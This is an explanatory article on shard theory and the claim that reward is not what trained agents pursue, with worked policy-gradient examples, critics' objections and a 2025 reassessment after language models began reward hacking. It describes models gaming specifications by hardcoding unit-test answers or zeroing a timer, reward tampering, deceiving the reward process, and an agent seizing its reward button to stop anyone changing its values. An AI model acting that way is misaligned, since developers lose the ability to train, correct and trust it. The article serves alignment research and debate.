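# Shard theory's 2022 claims and its authors' later assessments of them

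## What shard theory claimed in 2022

Shard theory is an account of how values form in systems that learn from reward, including human brains and artificial neural networks. Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, set it out in 2022 in a series of posts on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI alignment. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. Pope and Turner claimed that reward shapes how a learner makes decisions but usually doesn't become what the learner wants. They argued that reward instead produces many influences on the learner's decisions, each active only in some situations, which they called shards.

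*Shard Theory*, a 2022 series by Pope, Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith, collects twelve posts. The first, by Turner and Pope in July, argued that humans are the only known general intelligence with human values, so anyone who wants to produce such values should study how people come by them. Turner and Pope then wrote one post each, one arguing that the genome cannot write specific values into the brain and the other that evolution is a poor analogy for training AI. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* also appeared in July. In September, Pope and Turner set out the whole theory in *The shard theory of human values*. Turner wrote most of the later posts: a post on value drift, an October sketch of how to train an AI that cares about diamonds, three posts (one with Garrett Baker) against building agents that search for whatever plan scores highest, and an early December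 criticism of the usual way of dividing the alignment problem in two.

A wider group, Team Shard, formed around the idea. Some of its work came out of SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. One early result was David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), which laid out the vocabulary for a research programme before Pope and Turner had published their own full statement.

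### Reward, policy and credit

The theory is based on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and feedback. A system observes its situation, acts, and sometimes receives a reward. The reward is a number from a program or a human rater in an artificial system, and a signal from circuitry present at birth in an animal. The system's policy is the mapping from what it observes to the probabilities of its actions. In modern systems a neural network computes this mapping, and learning adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

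The hard part is credit assignment, which decides which computations or actions led to a reward and should become stronger. If a reward arrives after half a minute of activity, most of that activity may have had nothing to do with it. Policy gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, deal with this statistically. They raise the probability of actions that preceded more reward than expected and lower the probability of those that preceded less. In the simplest version, each update follows the rule

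change in weights = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. R is the reward that followed, b is the reward expected beforehand, and α is a step size.

Suppose an agent's policy has one weight, θ, and chooses the right-hand of two doors with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). Starting at θ = 0, where the chance is even, the agent goes right and gets a reward of 1 where it expected 0.5. With α set to 1, θ rises by 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the chance of going right next time rises from 50 to about 56 per cent. The reward affects the change in θ only by scaling it, which matters a good deal to the 2022 argument that agents will not come to want reward. A reinforcement event is an occasion like this one, when reward arrives and the learning process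 changes the agent.

### The baby and the juice pouch

A shard is an influence on decision-making, formed by past reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. Pope and Turner explained the idea using the example of a baby and a pouch of juice.

The baby begins with very little idea of what to do and a few built-in reward circuits, one of which responds to sugar on the tongue. The claims about how human values form rest on stronger assumptions about the brain than this. Eventually, more or less by accident, some juice gets into the baby's mouth. The sugar circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that had just been running, perhaps including the one that moved a hand toward a pouch in plain view. That computation is then more likely to run when a pouch is in view, but not when there is no pouch around, and it grows stronger each time it brings more juice. After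 enough of these events, the baby has a juice-shard, a tendency to seek juice when juice is near.

Udell told the same story with a lollipop and explained how small circuits combine. One circuit triggers reaching for bright red disks in the middle of the visual field, and another triggers crying. If crying brings an adult with a lollipop, credit assignment strengthens both circuits, and they begin to work as a chain. The reaching circuit alone is a subshard, a smaller circuit that is part of a shard. Udell supposed that the brain assigns credit crudely, roughly by strengthening whatever became active in the last thirty seconds, so it also strengthens many irrelevant twitches. But twitches do not reliably precede sugar, so on Udell's account they never build up surrounding subshards, though they may survive as tics.

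The same pattern applies beyond food. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, an institutional notice of October 2022, summarises the theory using the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it (telling a joke, deciding to meet). This forms a "friendship-shard" that inclines the person to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

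As the baby learns, it also builds a world model, an internal picture of what exists and what leads to what. Pope and Turner expected most shards to attach to things in that picture. The mature juice-shard is about the juice in the pouch, not the sensation of sweetness or the firing of the sugar circuit.

By then the baby has other shards, for toys and for the company of adults, and several may be active at once although the body can carry out only one plan. Pope and Turner described the shards as settling this by bidding, which is a metaphor, since a simple shard does no planning of its own. The juice-shard bids for a plan by affecting the baby's planning in ways that, in the past, made plans ending in juice more likely. If calling up a memory of juice has tended to end with the baby drinking some, reinforcement will have strengthened the habit of calling up that memory at the right moment.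 If recalling juice has never led to juice, there is no reason to expect the shard to call up the memory now.

The posts did not specify how strong each bid is or how the bids combine to produce an action. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022), an outside interpretation in machine learning terms, offers a guess. It describes shards as loosely coupled subnetworks, each more active the more the current situation resembles those in which it earned reward. The shards compete through something like a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities summing to one. If two shards scored 2 and 1, the first would prevail about 73 per cent of the time.

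According to shard theory, some shards develop into something more like planners. Udell gives the example of a student with an offer from a top law school who fears that life there would feed an egotistical streak. The student's other values are strong enough now to turn the offer down, but the student foresees that they might not be after years of reinforcement in that environment. Declining the offer keeps the egotistical shard out of situations that would strengthen it. Shards capable of such foresight should gain influence over time, because they keep receiving reinforcement while the simpler shards they bypass do not. In the softmax model, if two shards both start with a score of 1 and one rises to 5, the other's share of decisions falls from 50 per cent to under 2 per cent.

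Udell saw a set of shards as a utility function compressed to fit in a finite learner. Utility functions, the standard device in economics and decision theory for representing preferences, rank every possible outcome by how much an agent prefers it, and such a ranking is far too large for a brain to hold. He thought an agent whose shards compromised perfectly would behave roughly as if it had a utility function, while one whose shards compromised less well might alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar.

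The definition is broad, which Turner acknowledged was a drawback. He counted his own reluctance to take COVID tests as a "value", and traced it to the unpleasant isolation that had followed a positive result. He also insisted that the idea constrains what one should expect, because a shard needs a history of reinforcement in similar circumstances and so can't be invented to explain an arbitrary action. At the end of 2022 there was still no formal definition and no procedure for identifying the shards in a trained network.

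### Three things under one name

From the start, "shard theory" referred to more than one thing, and readers complained about the ambiguity. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, another outside reading, describes it as a collection of related claims that need to be evaluated separately.

Shard theory includes a theory of human values, which holds that people's values are shards produced by a fairly simple learning process acting on simple built-in rewards.

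Another claim is a hypothesis that training artificial networks with reward will give them several goals, each tied to a context. Turner gave the informal example of an agent that has learned to solve mazes in which it starts on the left and the exit, a red square, is somewhere in the right half. He expected the agent to have separate parts, one that favours going right and one that favours going to red things, rather than a single search for the exit that runs in every situation. The agent would then competently head right when no red squares were visible and head for red squares when they were. He conceded in the same exchange that the work had not reached the stage of precise predictions and that calling it a "theory" may have been a mistake.

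The name also covered recommendations for alignment. Udell drew two from the theory. The first was that, if an AI ends up with many shards, it is worth getting a few good ones into it even when the rest are alien, because the good ones will have some influence on what the system finally does. The second was that, if the schedule of rewards shapes the resulting values in a lawful way, researchers can learn that relation and use it. Pope went further in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), where he argued that an AI should form its values, as far as possible, by the same kind of process that forms human ones. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces every visible detail better than a second painter could, but it misses the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. Someone who does not know which features matter does better to repeat the process that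 made the original, and Pope thought people do not know which features of their own values matter.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. People might have shards while language models do not, or the reverse. Turner pointed out that one can hold that reward does not become an agent's goal without predicting that a network will contain distinct, context-dependent parts. Evidence for one of these two claims is not necessarily evidence for the other.

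### Chan's nine theses

The most convenient inventory comes from outside the group. In December 2022 Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, reduced the programme to nine theses, with the caution that he was probably misrepresenting Team Shard in a few places. In paraphrase:

1. Agents are best modelled as made up of shards.
2. Most shards concern things in the agent's world model, not raw sensations or reward.
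3. Active shards bid for plans, in ways that reinforcement learning has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor guide to what the trained agent pursues.
5. Shards that act strategically toward a goal will take control from those that do not.
6. An agent's final values depend heavily on the path its training took, and rather little on the design of its network.
7. Designers can reliably shape those values by varying the schedule of rewards.
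8. Goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit in new situations of a goal other than the one the training was meant to teach, is not a problem that alignment research must solve separately.
9. The theory is a good model of how human values form.

Chan's ninth line belongs to the theory of human values, the seventh and eighth belong to the recommendations, and the rest belong mainly to the hypothesis about trained agents. The idea behind the oddly worded eighth line is that a designer who understood how rewards produce values could aim directly for good values, even with a reward function that does not describe them.

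In the discussion that followed, Turner objected to Chan's use of the idea of selection to express doubts about the fourth thesis. Chan had written that if one selects agents hard enough for doing well at something, one should end up with agents that care about something like it. Turner replied that he did not know what selecting "hard enough" meant until someone described the mechanism. He noted that training that rewards human approval is consistent with the goal of winning approval, but equally consistent with the goal of winning approval until next year and then doing something else. The rewards are the same in both cases, so describing training as selection does not establish which goal the agent acquires.

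Udell had said in advance that shard theory would count as a success if it could predict, before training, which specific values a given schedule of rewards would produce. He thought the attempt would probably fail, and that some of the theory's confident predictions could be tested immediately on existing systems. There are therefore four questions to ask about each claim: what its authors said in 2022, what it predicted, whether anyone tested the prediction, and what the authors later said about it.

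## The 2022 argument that agents will not come to want reward

The best-known claim connected with shard theory appeared about six weeks before the full statement of the theory and does not depend on it. Turner made it in July 2022 in *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay that grew out of conversations with Pope (Turner wasn't sure which of them had the idea). He argued against the view that a system trained with reward will try to get reward once it is clever enough. He had held this view himself throughout his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory. People who hold it worry about wireheading, in which an agent takes over the source of its reward and keeps it switched on, whatever happens to the task.

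The view had textbook support. Turner quoted a standard definition of reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and found similar lines in the field's leading surveys. He thought many of the writers meant this literally and offered little or no evidence for it.

### Three claims and a definition

Turner's reply contains three claims, though he numbered only two. One is that nothing in the meaning of "reinforcement learning" makes reward the thing a trained agent tries to get, so anyone who expects that outcome has to argue for it. Another is that reward functions do not represent goals. A utility function ranks outcomes, whereas reward, on Turner's account, is a signal that changes the learner. The last is a prediction that trained agents will not come to value the reward signal for its own sake and above other things. This prediction could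 be false even if the other two claims are true.

Testing the prediction requires a way to tell what an agent wants. Turner used the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Offered either pizza with no reward or reward with no pizza, such an agent takes the reward. It need not represent reward explicitly or search for ways to get it. A high score doesn't show that an agent is a reward optimizer, since an agent that always puts the trash away and is always rewarded for it has never had to choose between the two. Most training runs never offer that choice, so they give no evidence either way.

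Turner thought that generally intelligent agents would still have secondary, weaker values about reward, as people seem to. In a footnote he guessed that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. That comes close to failing his own test, so his prediction depends heavily on the word "primarily". He did add, though, that he did not know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signals.

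### What a reward does to a policy

The argument for the prediction starts from the policy-gradient rule, which follows from a short calculation. For a single decision in situation s, the reward that a policy can expect is

J(θ) = Σₐ π(a | s) R(a)

where θ stands for the weights and the sum runs over the possible actions. Because ∇π = π ∇log π, the direction in which this expected reward rises fastest is

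∇J = Σₐ π(a | s) R(a) ∇log π(a | s)

This is an average over the actions that the policy itself takes, so a training program can estimate it by letting the policy act and seeing what reward comes back. Subtracting the expected reward makes the estimate less noisy and leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to one. Writing A, the advantage, for R − b gives the update rule from the two-door example:

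Δθ = α·A·∇log π(a | s)

The advantage A only scales the update. The gradient ∇log π(a | s), which depends on the policy, the situation and the action, determines which weights change and in what proportion. The policy takes s as input and does not receive A, unless the designer includes reward in what the agent observes. If reward is not included, deleting the reward function after training would not change how the policy acts.

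A constructed example, which is not Turner's, shows what follows. Suppose a policy picks up an object with probability σ(w·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a score into a probability. The vector x has two features. The first is 1 when trash is in view, and the second is 1 when a thought of reward is active in the agent. Both weights start at zero, so w = (0, 0), and α = A = 1. For the action of picking up, ∇log σ(w·x) works out as (1 − σ(w·x))·x. The agent now sees some trash, has no thought of reward, picks the trash up and receives a reward. With x = (1, 0), the update is

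Δw = 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) × (1, 0) = (0.5, 0)

The agent's chance of picking up trash it sees rises from 50 to about 62 per cent. The thought of reward has gained no weight, so if the agent thinks of reward tomorrow with no trash around, it will be no more inclined to act than before.

If the thought of reward had been active at the time, x would have been (1, 1), and both weights would have risen to 0.5. Turner illustrated the two cases with pizza. When someone goes out for pizza thinking about friends, the nearby shop and their wallet, the reward from the first bite strengthens those thoughts. When someone eats while thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be, the reward strengthens that thought too, and they become a little more inclined to act for the sake of reward. But only part of the reinforcement goes to thoughts of reward, because this person was also thinking about the shop and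 the food.

The same rule supports Turner's claim that reward functions do not represent goals. By the thousandth time the agent puts trash in the can, the training program may predict the reward of 1 exactly, in which case A is zero and the weights do not change. The clean floor is worth as much as it was the first time, but the same reward no longer teaches the agent anything. Turner noted that practitioners already use rewards that do not represent goals in reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning. He concluded that designers should stop looking for an objective that would be safe to maximize and instead ask what kinds of thinking a schedule of rewards will build.

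The essay originally went further. Turner wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, so an agent that doesn't think about reward before getting it will not become a reward optimizer, because there will be no such thoughts to strengthen. On 15 November 2022 he added a correction saying that this account of policy gradients is not true in general, and he revised the text to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The difference doesn't appear in the constructed example because its features are fixed. In a deep network, the update also changes the weights that compute the features, and it can create new connections. For example, an agent might predict that pizza will be rewarding without that prediction affecting whether it reaches for a slice, and an update could then connect the two.

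Turner still thought that this was only one of many directions in which values could develop, and that the most direct route to a reward optimizer starts with decisions already motivated by reward. To support this, he suggested that networks most easily learn things that build on concepts they already have. For example, an animal that runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry things. This is a reasonable guess about how networks learn, but it is much weaker than the claim that agents will not come to want reward.

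One objection is that an agent might think early in training that putting trash away leads to reward, and that training would then strengthen this thought. Turner replied that an agent trained in a blue room might equally think that putting trash away leads to blue walls, and he saw no reason to single out either thought. But the colour of the walls can change from task to task, while every successful task brings reward. Turner conceded something close to this elsewhere in *Reward is not the optimization target*. If an agent trains on a broad range of tasks, such as mazes and sonnets, all of them might strengthen reward-directed thinking, while each task strengthens only the thinking specific to it.

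The constructed example can be extended to three tasks to show how large this effect might be. Each task has its own feature, and a thought of reward is active in all of them. After one rewarded action in each task, with α and A still at 1, the task features have weights of 0.50, 0.38 and 0.29, and the thought of reward has a weight of 1.17. On an unfamiliar fourth task, where only the thought of reward is active, the agent acts with a probability of about 76 per cent. Turner answered that training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities, and that wanting reward is only one of the values that would produce the same decisions. The numbers also depend on the thought of reward being present from the start. Turner had no particular reason to expect this in 2022, but later accepted it for language models.

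### Convergence, selection and the reward button

Some mathematical results do seem to say that agents end up maximizing reward. These are convergence theorems, which give conditions under which a learning algorithm is certain to reach the best possible policy for a given reward function. Turner used value iteration as his example. This algorithm keeps a table with an estimated value for every state of the world, and repeatedly updates each entry using

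V(s) = maxₐ [r + γV(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is a discount on later rewards. A large reward anywhere in the table raises the value of neighbouring states, then of their neighbours, until it reaches the state that the agent is in.

Suppose that staying at home brings a reward of 1 at every step and that γ is 0.9. Staying at home forever is then worth 10. A drug on the other side of the world brings a single reward of 100, which is worth about 35 after a discount of ten steps, even if the journey itself brings nothing. Value iteration therefore sends the agent across the world for the drug. Turner, whose example was cocaine, pointed out that people's learning algorithms don't force them to make such a trip. An algorithm that learns from experience could guarantee this result only by trying everything, and an agent that tried every action would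 soon die. Real agents therefore avoid much of the exploration that the theorems require, including, Turner argued, exploration of wireheading.

This argument shows that the theorems don't prove trained agents will maximize reward, but it doesn't rule that out. An agent that can predict consequences may be able to tell that something would be rewarding without trying it. One commenter observed that some people do travel abroad for easier access to drugs.

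Turner also disputed the argument that, because training keeps whatever gets high reward, it should produce agents that want high reward. He replied that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in getting copies of its genes into later generations, but produced people who want other things, so being selected for X does not in general imply wanting X. He also gave an example in which an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, so an agent that wants reward has no advantage over one that wants to reach the goal.

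Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought this needed a far stronger assumption than Turner had admitted. Unless reward and task completion go together perfectly in practice, an agent that understands the world well gets more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs, and in five of them the human rater rewards only the appearance of a finished job. An agent aiming for reward can collect it all 100 times, while one aiming to finish the jobs collects it 95 times. Christiano expected such differences to make gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, favour reward-directed policies over time.

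Turner answered that many complications keep real training from producing a policy with the highest possible reward. He said Christiano's description of training fits simple policy gradients but not every algorithm. This is fair, but a persistent advantage of five in a hundred can have an effect even if the agent never reaches the highest possible reward. Turner's argument about selection works best where the reward is accurate, and human ratings are often inaccurate.

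Steven Byrnes, who studies alignment through the brain's learning systems, agreed with most of the essay but found it too confident and too general. He argued that when reward and task completion are closely correlated in an agent's first examples, the agent may come to like the idea of completing the task, the idea of reward itself, or both to different degrees, and that it is hard to predict which. He would have written that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. The policy-gradient rule justifies only this weaker claim, since it is compatible with all of these outcomes, and the result depends on which features are active when the early rewards arrive.

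Turner's remaining argument is about agents that already value something other than reward. Suppose a person trains an AI by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash away, and the AI comes to care about trash being put away. When the AI later learns what the button does, it can predict that if it presses the button, credit assignment will strengthen its tendency to do so, and it will end up pressing buttons while the trash piles up. The AI doesn't want that outcome, so it doesn't press the button. The same reasoning holds for almost any goal other than reward, and Turner thought it explained why people, who care about things like their dogs, mostly don't wirehead.

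This would protect an agent only after it had acquired other values and could foresee how training would change it. Turner believed, without much confidence, that the other values would come first. An agent that hit the button by accident early in training might get hooked, so he advised keeping the button out of reach until the agent could understand its effects, just as one keeps cocaine out of a crib. Shard theory adds a further difficulty: simple shards do not plan, so only an agent whose shards had developed some foresight could refuse the button for this reason. Pope pointed out that such an agent might well seize the button anyway, to prevent anyone from using it to change its values. He counted that as seeking power rather than reward, but the button's builders would still lose control of it.

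Turner concluded that wireheading had never been a likely problem for agents trained this way, without a specific account of how thoughts about getting reward would come to dominate their decisions. He said he knew of no such account and would like to hear one. One reader wondered how anyone could come up with one without first paying attention to the hypothesis.

### The target of training and the target of the policy

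The calculation of ∇J shows that a policy-gradient algorithm does adjust the policy toward higher expected reward. In that sense reward is the target of the training process, and several readers thought the textbooks had meant only this. One of them disliked the essay's title because it implied a single optimization target. He proposed speaking separately of the target of the algorithm and the target of the policy, and never of the target of "the agent", since that word can mean either. He predicted that reinforcement learning researchers would mostly give sensible answers if asked about "the target of the policy".

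Others said the alignment field already knew this. Evan Hubinger had co-written a 2019 paper on learned optimization that distinguished the training objective from whatever objective the trained system acquires. He replied that the paper had stated explicitly that nobody knew how to make an agent optimize for a specified reward function, and that by 2022 most serious alignment researchers understood the distinction. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, had changed his own thinking in a similar way some time before. He thought Turner had put the point far too strongly and that fewer people were making the mistake than Turner supposed.

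Turner said he had considered the possibility that most researchers already understood the point, but had rejected that possibility because they kept saying things that suggested otherwise. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, often had to explain the point himself and found that people understood it when they heard it but had not applied it to their other beliefs about alignment.

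Separating the two targets makes the claim about definitions easy to accept, since knowing that an algorithm increases reward does not establish what the agent it trains wants. It also makes the claim about reward functions look partly like a dispute about wording. One of Hubinger's co-authors remarked that a rule for deciding what to reinforce could perfectly well be called an "objective", and that whether to call it one is a question about the word. A designer may write a reward function to express a goal, but Turner denied that the agent acquires the goal from the reward function, and that denial has consequences whichever word people use.

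### Agents that plan

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, made the most persistent technical objection, based on the distinction between model-free and model-based methods. A model-free method adjusts behaviour directly in response to rewarded experience, while a model-based method uses a model of the world to predict the consequences of actions before choosing one. A tree search looks ahead through possible moves and picks the line with the best result, and Gwern asked in what sense it does *not* optimize reward.

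Turner agreed that a search run directly on reward does optimize it. He had already conceded this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its world and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, though he thought AIXI had no practical relevance to alignment. When he checked his essay, he found that he had not made its scope clear. Since 18 September 2023, *Reward is not the optimization target* has had a note at the top limiting its scope to model-free policy gradients, including REINFORCE, the simplest such method, and PPO, a widely used refinement of it. Turner later insisted that this restriction applied to his analysis and that the lesson was broader.

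Turner and Gwern continued to disagree about AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero combines a network that estimates how good a position is with a tree search that uses those estimates. Turner did not think the combination optimizes reward, because most of its strength comes from the learned estimates, which may track winning, capturing pieces, or something stranger. Gwern replied that with enough search the program reaches the ends of games and their true rewards, so errors in the estimates no longer matter. He called the network a cache for the search. As evidence, he noted that such programs, when ahead, give up pieces or territory to make a narrow win safer, since the reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

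A thought experiment helps show where each of them is right. Suppose someone reversed the reward after training, so that it was 1 for losing and 0 for winning. Near the end of a game, where the search can reach final positions, AlphaZero would immediately start playing to lose. In the opening, where the search stops long before the end and relies on the network's old estimates, it would keep playing to win until it had retrained. How far reward is the program's target therefore depends on how much the search, rather than the network's estimates, determines its moves, which is close to the criterion Turner himself used.

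Gwern's other objection, which applies even within the scope Turner had chosen, was that a model-free algorithm can train a network that does something like model-based reasoning internally. Gwern asked readers to imagine an agent choosing between two levers, of which only the left one gives reward. A simple network with no inputs, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull left. If training stops and the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left forever, as Turner would predict. But a network with memory that receives its reward history as input, and trains through many such switches, can learn to follow the reward. After a new switch, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times without reward and then changes to the other, even though its weights stay fixed.

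This fits the mechanism that Turner described, because the policy observes reward as one of its features, and using that feature helped in training. It does not quite produce a reward optimizer by his definition either, because the levers offer no task separate from reward, so the policy never has to choose between the two. But it shows that restricting the claim to model-free algorithms doesn't guarantee that it holds. A policy that can observe or predict reward, in an environment where doing so helps, may learn to pursue reward under REINFORCE or any other method.

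### Turner's retrospective and the dispute with Bengio

In LessWrong's review of 2022 posts, held over the winter of 2023–24, Olli Järviniemi ranked *Reward is not the optimization target* among the best of the year. He said that, unlike earlier writing, it had made him understand the difference between what training optimizes and what a trained system wants. He later withdrew his review, partly because he didn't know the algorithms well and partly in deference to people who disagreed with Turner. Later still, he restored it with a clarification. By then he thought that various kinds of reward-seeking behaviour were very likely, and he regretted that readers might have taken his review to suggest the opposite. He considered such behaviour entirely compatible with the essay's basic point, that an agent's pursuit of reward isn't a tautology.

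In his retrospective, Turner called the essay the most important post he had written in 2022. He did not withdraw any of its claims, but he regretted getting carried away with his circle's terminology and conventions, which he thought had limited the essay's reach. He had also become less attached to the project of predicting which shards would form, because he now expected the most important AI systems to be tool-like language models.

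Turner also reported that the mistake was still common, and gave the example of Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. In Turner's account, Bengio gave a talk at an alignment workshop with a slide that presented reinforcement learning as producing agents that maximize reward. Turner challenged him during questions, and Bengio was incredulous that anyone disagreed. They talked afterwards, and Turner sent him the essay, but Bengio disagreed with that too. Turner found this especially worrying because Bengio has considerable influence on AI policy. He feared that people would come to distrust a useful family of training methods because of words like "reward" and "agent".

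A reader of the retrospective suggested that Bengio had been describing what the training process selects for, while Turner had been describing what the resulting policy does. Turner disagreed. Bengio's next slide cited a paper by Michael Cohen and colleagues arguing that advanced agents would interfere with the source of their reward, and Turner was fairly sure Bengio had meant that trained policies would, by default, keep maximizing reward in situations unlike their training. Turner added that Bengio later seemed to back away from this claim, in a way that was hard to reconcile with the slides. The retrospective gives only Turner's side of the exchange. If his account is correct, Bengio was predicting how trained policies behave in new situations, and neither the definition of reinforcement learning nor the policy-gradient rule could show which of them was right.

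## The reward claim after language models

By 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to train language models to write code, and the models often cheated. A model asked to write a function might hardcode the answers to the unit tests that check whether it works. People called this "reward hacking", and some asked Turner whether it meant that reward was the optimization target after all. One critic on LessWrong was sure it did, and said that Claude, Anthropic's language model, hacks its rewards because reward is what it optimizes. The critic also called the 2022 essay harmful and said its argument covered only a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents.

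Turner answered in a new essay, arguing that the reward hacking of 2025 does not show this. LessWrong's *Reward Functions* index dates the essay to 19 December 2025, almost three and a half years after the original.

### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

Turner traced the confusion to a 2016 definition by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which covered two different kinds of behaviour. In the first, which Turner called reward optimization, an AI tries to increase the numerical reward for its own sake. It might do this by reward tampering, which means changing the mechanism that computes or records the reward, for example by overwriting its reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. It might also search for the output that scores highest with the particular network grading it. The second is specification gaming, in which an AI meets the letter of a task in an unintended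 way, as with the hardcoded tests. Turner thought that people had observed almost entirely specification gaming in language models. It was common, and he said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut more corners than any other deployed model he had used.

He said the 2022 essay was only about reward optimization. He had nearly conceded that some of its predictions were wrong, and had drafted a post saying so, before a nagging unease led him to remember that the essay was not about specification gaming. He blamed the word "reward" for misleading both him and his readers. He thought that if people had simply said that models game specifications a lot, few would have taken this as evidence against the essay.

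The policy-gradient rule partly supports him, because it predicts specification gaming whenever the reward is faulty. The trash example works the same way if the model sees a failing test instead of trash, and types in the expected answer instead of picking trash up. If the test then passes and the model is rewarded, it becomes more likely to type in the answer next time, whether or not it was thinking about reward.

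MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a real case from that year. OpenAI built a reward model, a network that scores outputs during training, to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention such creatures, OpenAI used their outputs to fine-tune new models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. This could have happened without ChatGPT wanting a high score or knowing that goblins would bring one.

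Ariana Azarbal's *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) divides the term differently. It distinguishes misspecified-reward exploitation, in which training reinforces bad behaviour that scores well, from task gaming, in which a model cheats on a task that its instructions describe. The goblins are an example of misspecified-reward exploitation without task gaming. Neither category depends on whether the model wants reward, the question Turner's division was meant to isolate.

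Some cases are hard to place in his division. One commenter described an AI that had to minimize the time a function took to run and overwrote the timer to read zero. This looks like tampering, but it could also be an unintended way of meeting the specification. Another commenter suggested tracing the causal chain from the world to the reward signal and asking where the AI intervenes. He counted the timer, like a camera, as an input to the reward function rather than part of it. This rule is workable, but the boundary between the input and the reward function may depend on little more than how an engineer arranged the code.

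### The argument Turner withdrew

Turner gave up one of his 2022 arguments. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if training strengthened thoughts of reward early on, and that a system early in training would not know about reward. He still found this plausible for people, who come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But language models learn to predict a vast amount of text in pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. By then they already have the concept of reward and have read a good deal about AIs that pursue it.

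Turner said he had missed this because he did not yet understand language models deeply. He had been most comfortable thinking about robots, like the one in his diamond proposal, which learns from a person pressing a reward button. He did note in 2022 that starting from a pretrained language model would change things in ways he had not analysed.

The constructed example of the trash-collecting agent shows how much the change matters. The agent acts with probability σ(w·x), and x records whether trash is in view and whether a thought of reward is active. When only the trash feature was active, the thought of reward gained no weight. If a pretrained agent is thinking about reward as it picks up the trash, then x = (1, 1), and the same rule gives

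Δw = 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) × (1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)

Suppose the agent later thinks of reward with no trash in view, so that x = (0, 1). Training has raised its probability of acting in this case from 0.50 to σ(0.5), or about 0.62, so the thought of reward alone now makes it more likely to act.

With α and A still at 1, a second reward raises both weights to about 0.77, and they stay equal through further training as long as the two features occur together. Someone who watched only the training would see an agent that reliably puts trash away, but couldn't tell how much of this depended on the trash and how much on the thought of reward.

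*Physics of RL* describes a toy mathematical model of when training favours reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. In this model, reasoning about reward can be very improbable at the start and still dominate after training, if the training is diverse enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales.

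A rough version of the trash example suggests why. Suppose an agent trains on N tasks and succeeds k times at each, and each success adds about one unit of weight to every active feature. A feature specific to one task then gains k units. If the thought of reward is active in a fraction p of all successes, it gains pNk units, so it overtakes the task-specific features once N is greater than 1/p. For a thought active in one success in a hundred, that takes more than 100 tasks. The calculation leaves out a lot, including whether thinking about reward helps the agent succeed. But it makes Turner's 2022 concession about broad training look more important than he treated it at the time, since pretraining supplies the thought and a wide range of tasks can then amplify it.

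Turner gave three reasons for thinking reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022. One was the models' prior knowledge of reward. Another was what he called self-fulfilling misalignment. Models learn from their pretraining text the stereotype that smart AIs are always trying to get reward, and a model that takes itself to be a smart AI may then act it out. The third was that he had come to believe that aligning a model, or making it corrigible (willing to accept correction), was much easier than he had thought. If developers can easily give a language model the priorities they choose, they can easily make it prioritize getting reward. Turner thought telling the model to do so might be enough. He also sketched a training method in which developers tell the model to complete tasks in order to maximize a numerical reward, collect its outputs, and train on them with that instruction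 removed.

### Two forecasts

Even so, Turner predicted that reinforcement learning would not "spontaneously" turn a system into a reward optimizer, and he wrote resolution criteria for two forecasts. His main forecast resolves yes if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication demonstrates a system, trained by reinforcement learning, that meets all of these conditions:

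- **Choice.** When the system has a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70 per cent of the time, across diverse tasks.
- **Origin.** The behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning. Nobody instructed the system to maximize reward or fine-tuned it on examples of doing so.
- **Interference.** The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns the reward. Merely finding an unintended way to complete the task does not count.

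His stricter forecast requires all of this, plus at least one of three kinds of evidence that imitation was not the cause. Someone might replicate the result in a model whose pretraining data contained no text about AI. The result might persist after researchers reliably removed the model's stereotypes about badly behaved AIs. Or a credible analysis might trace the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

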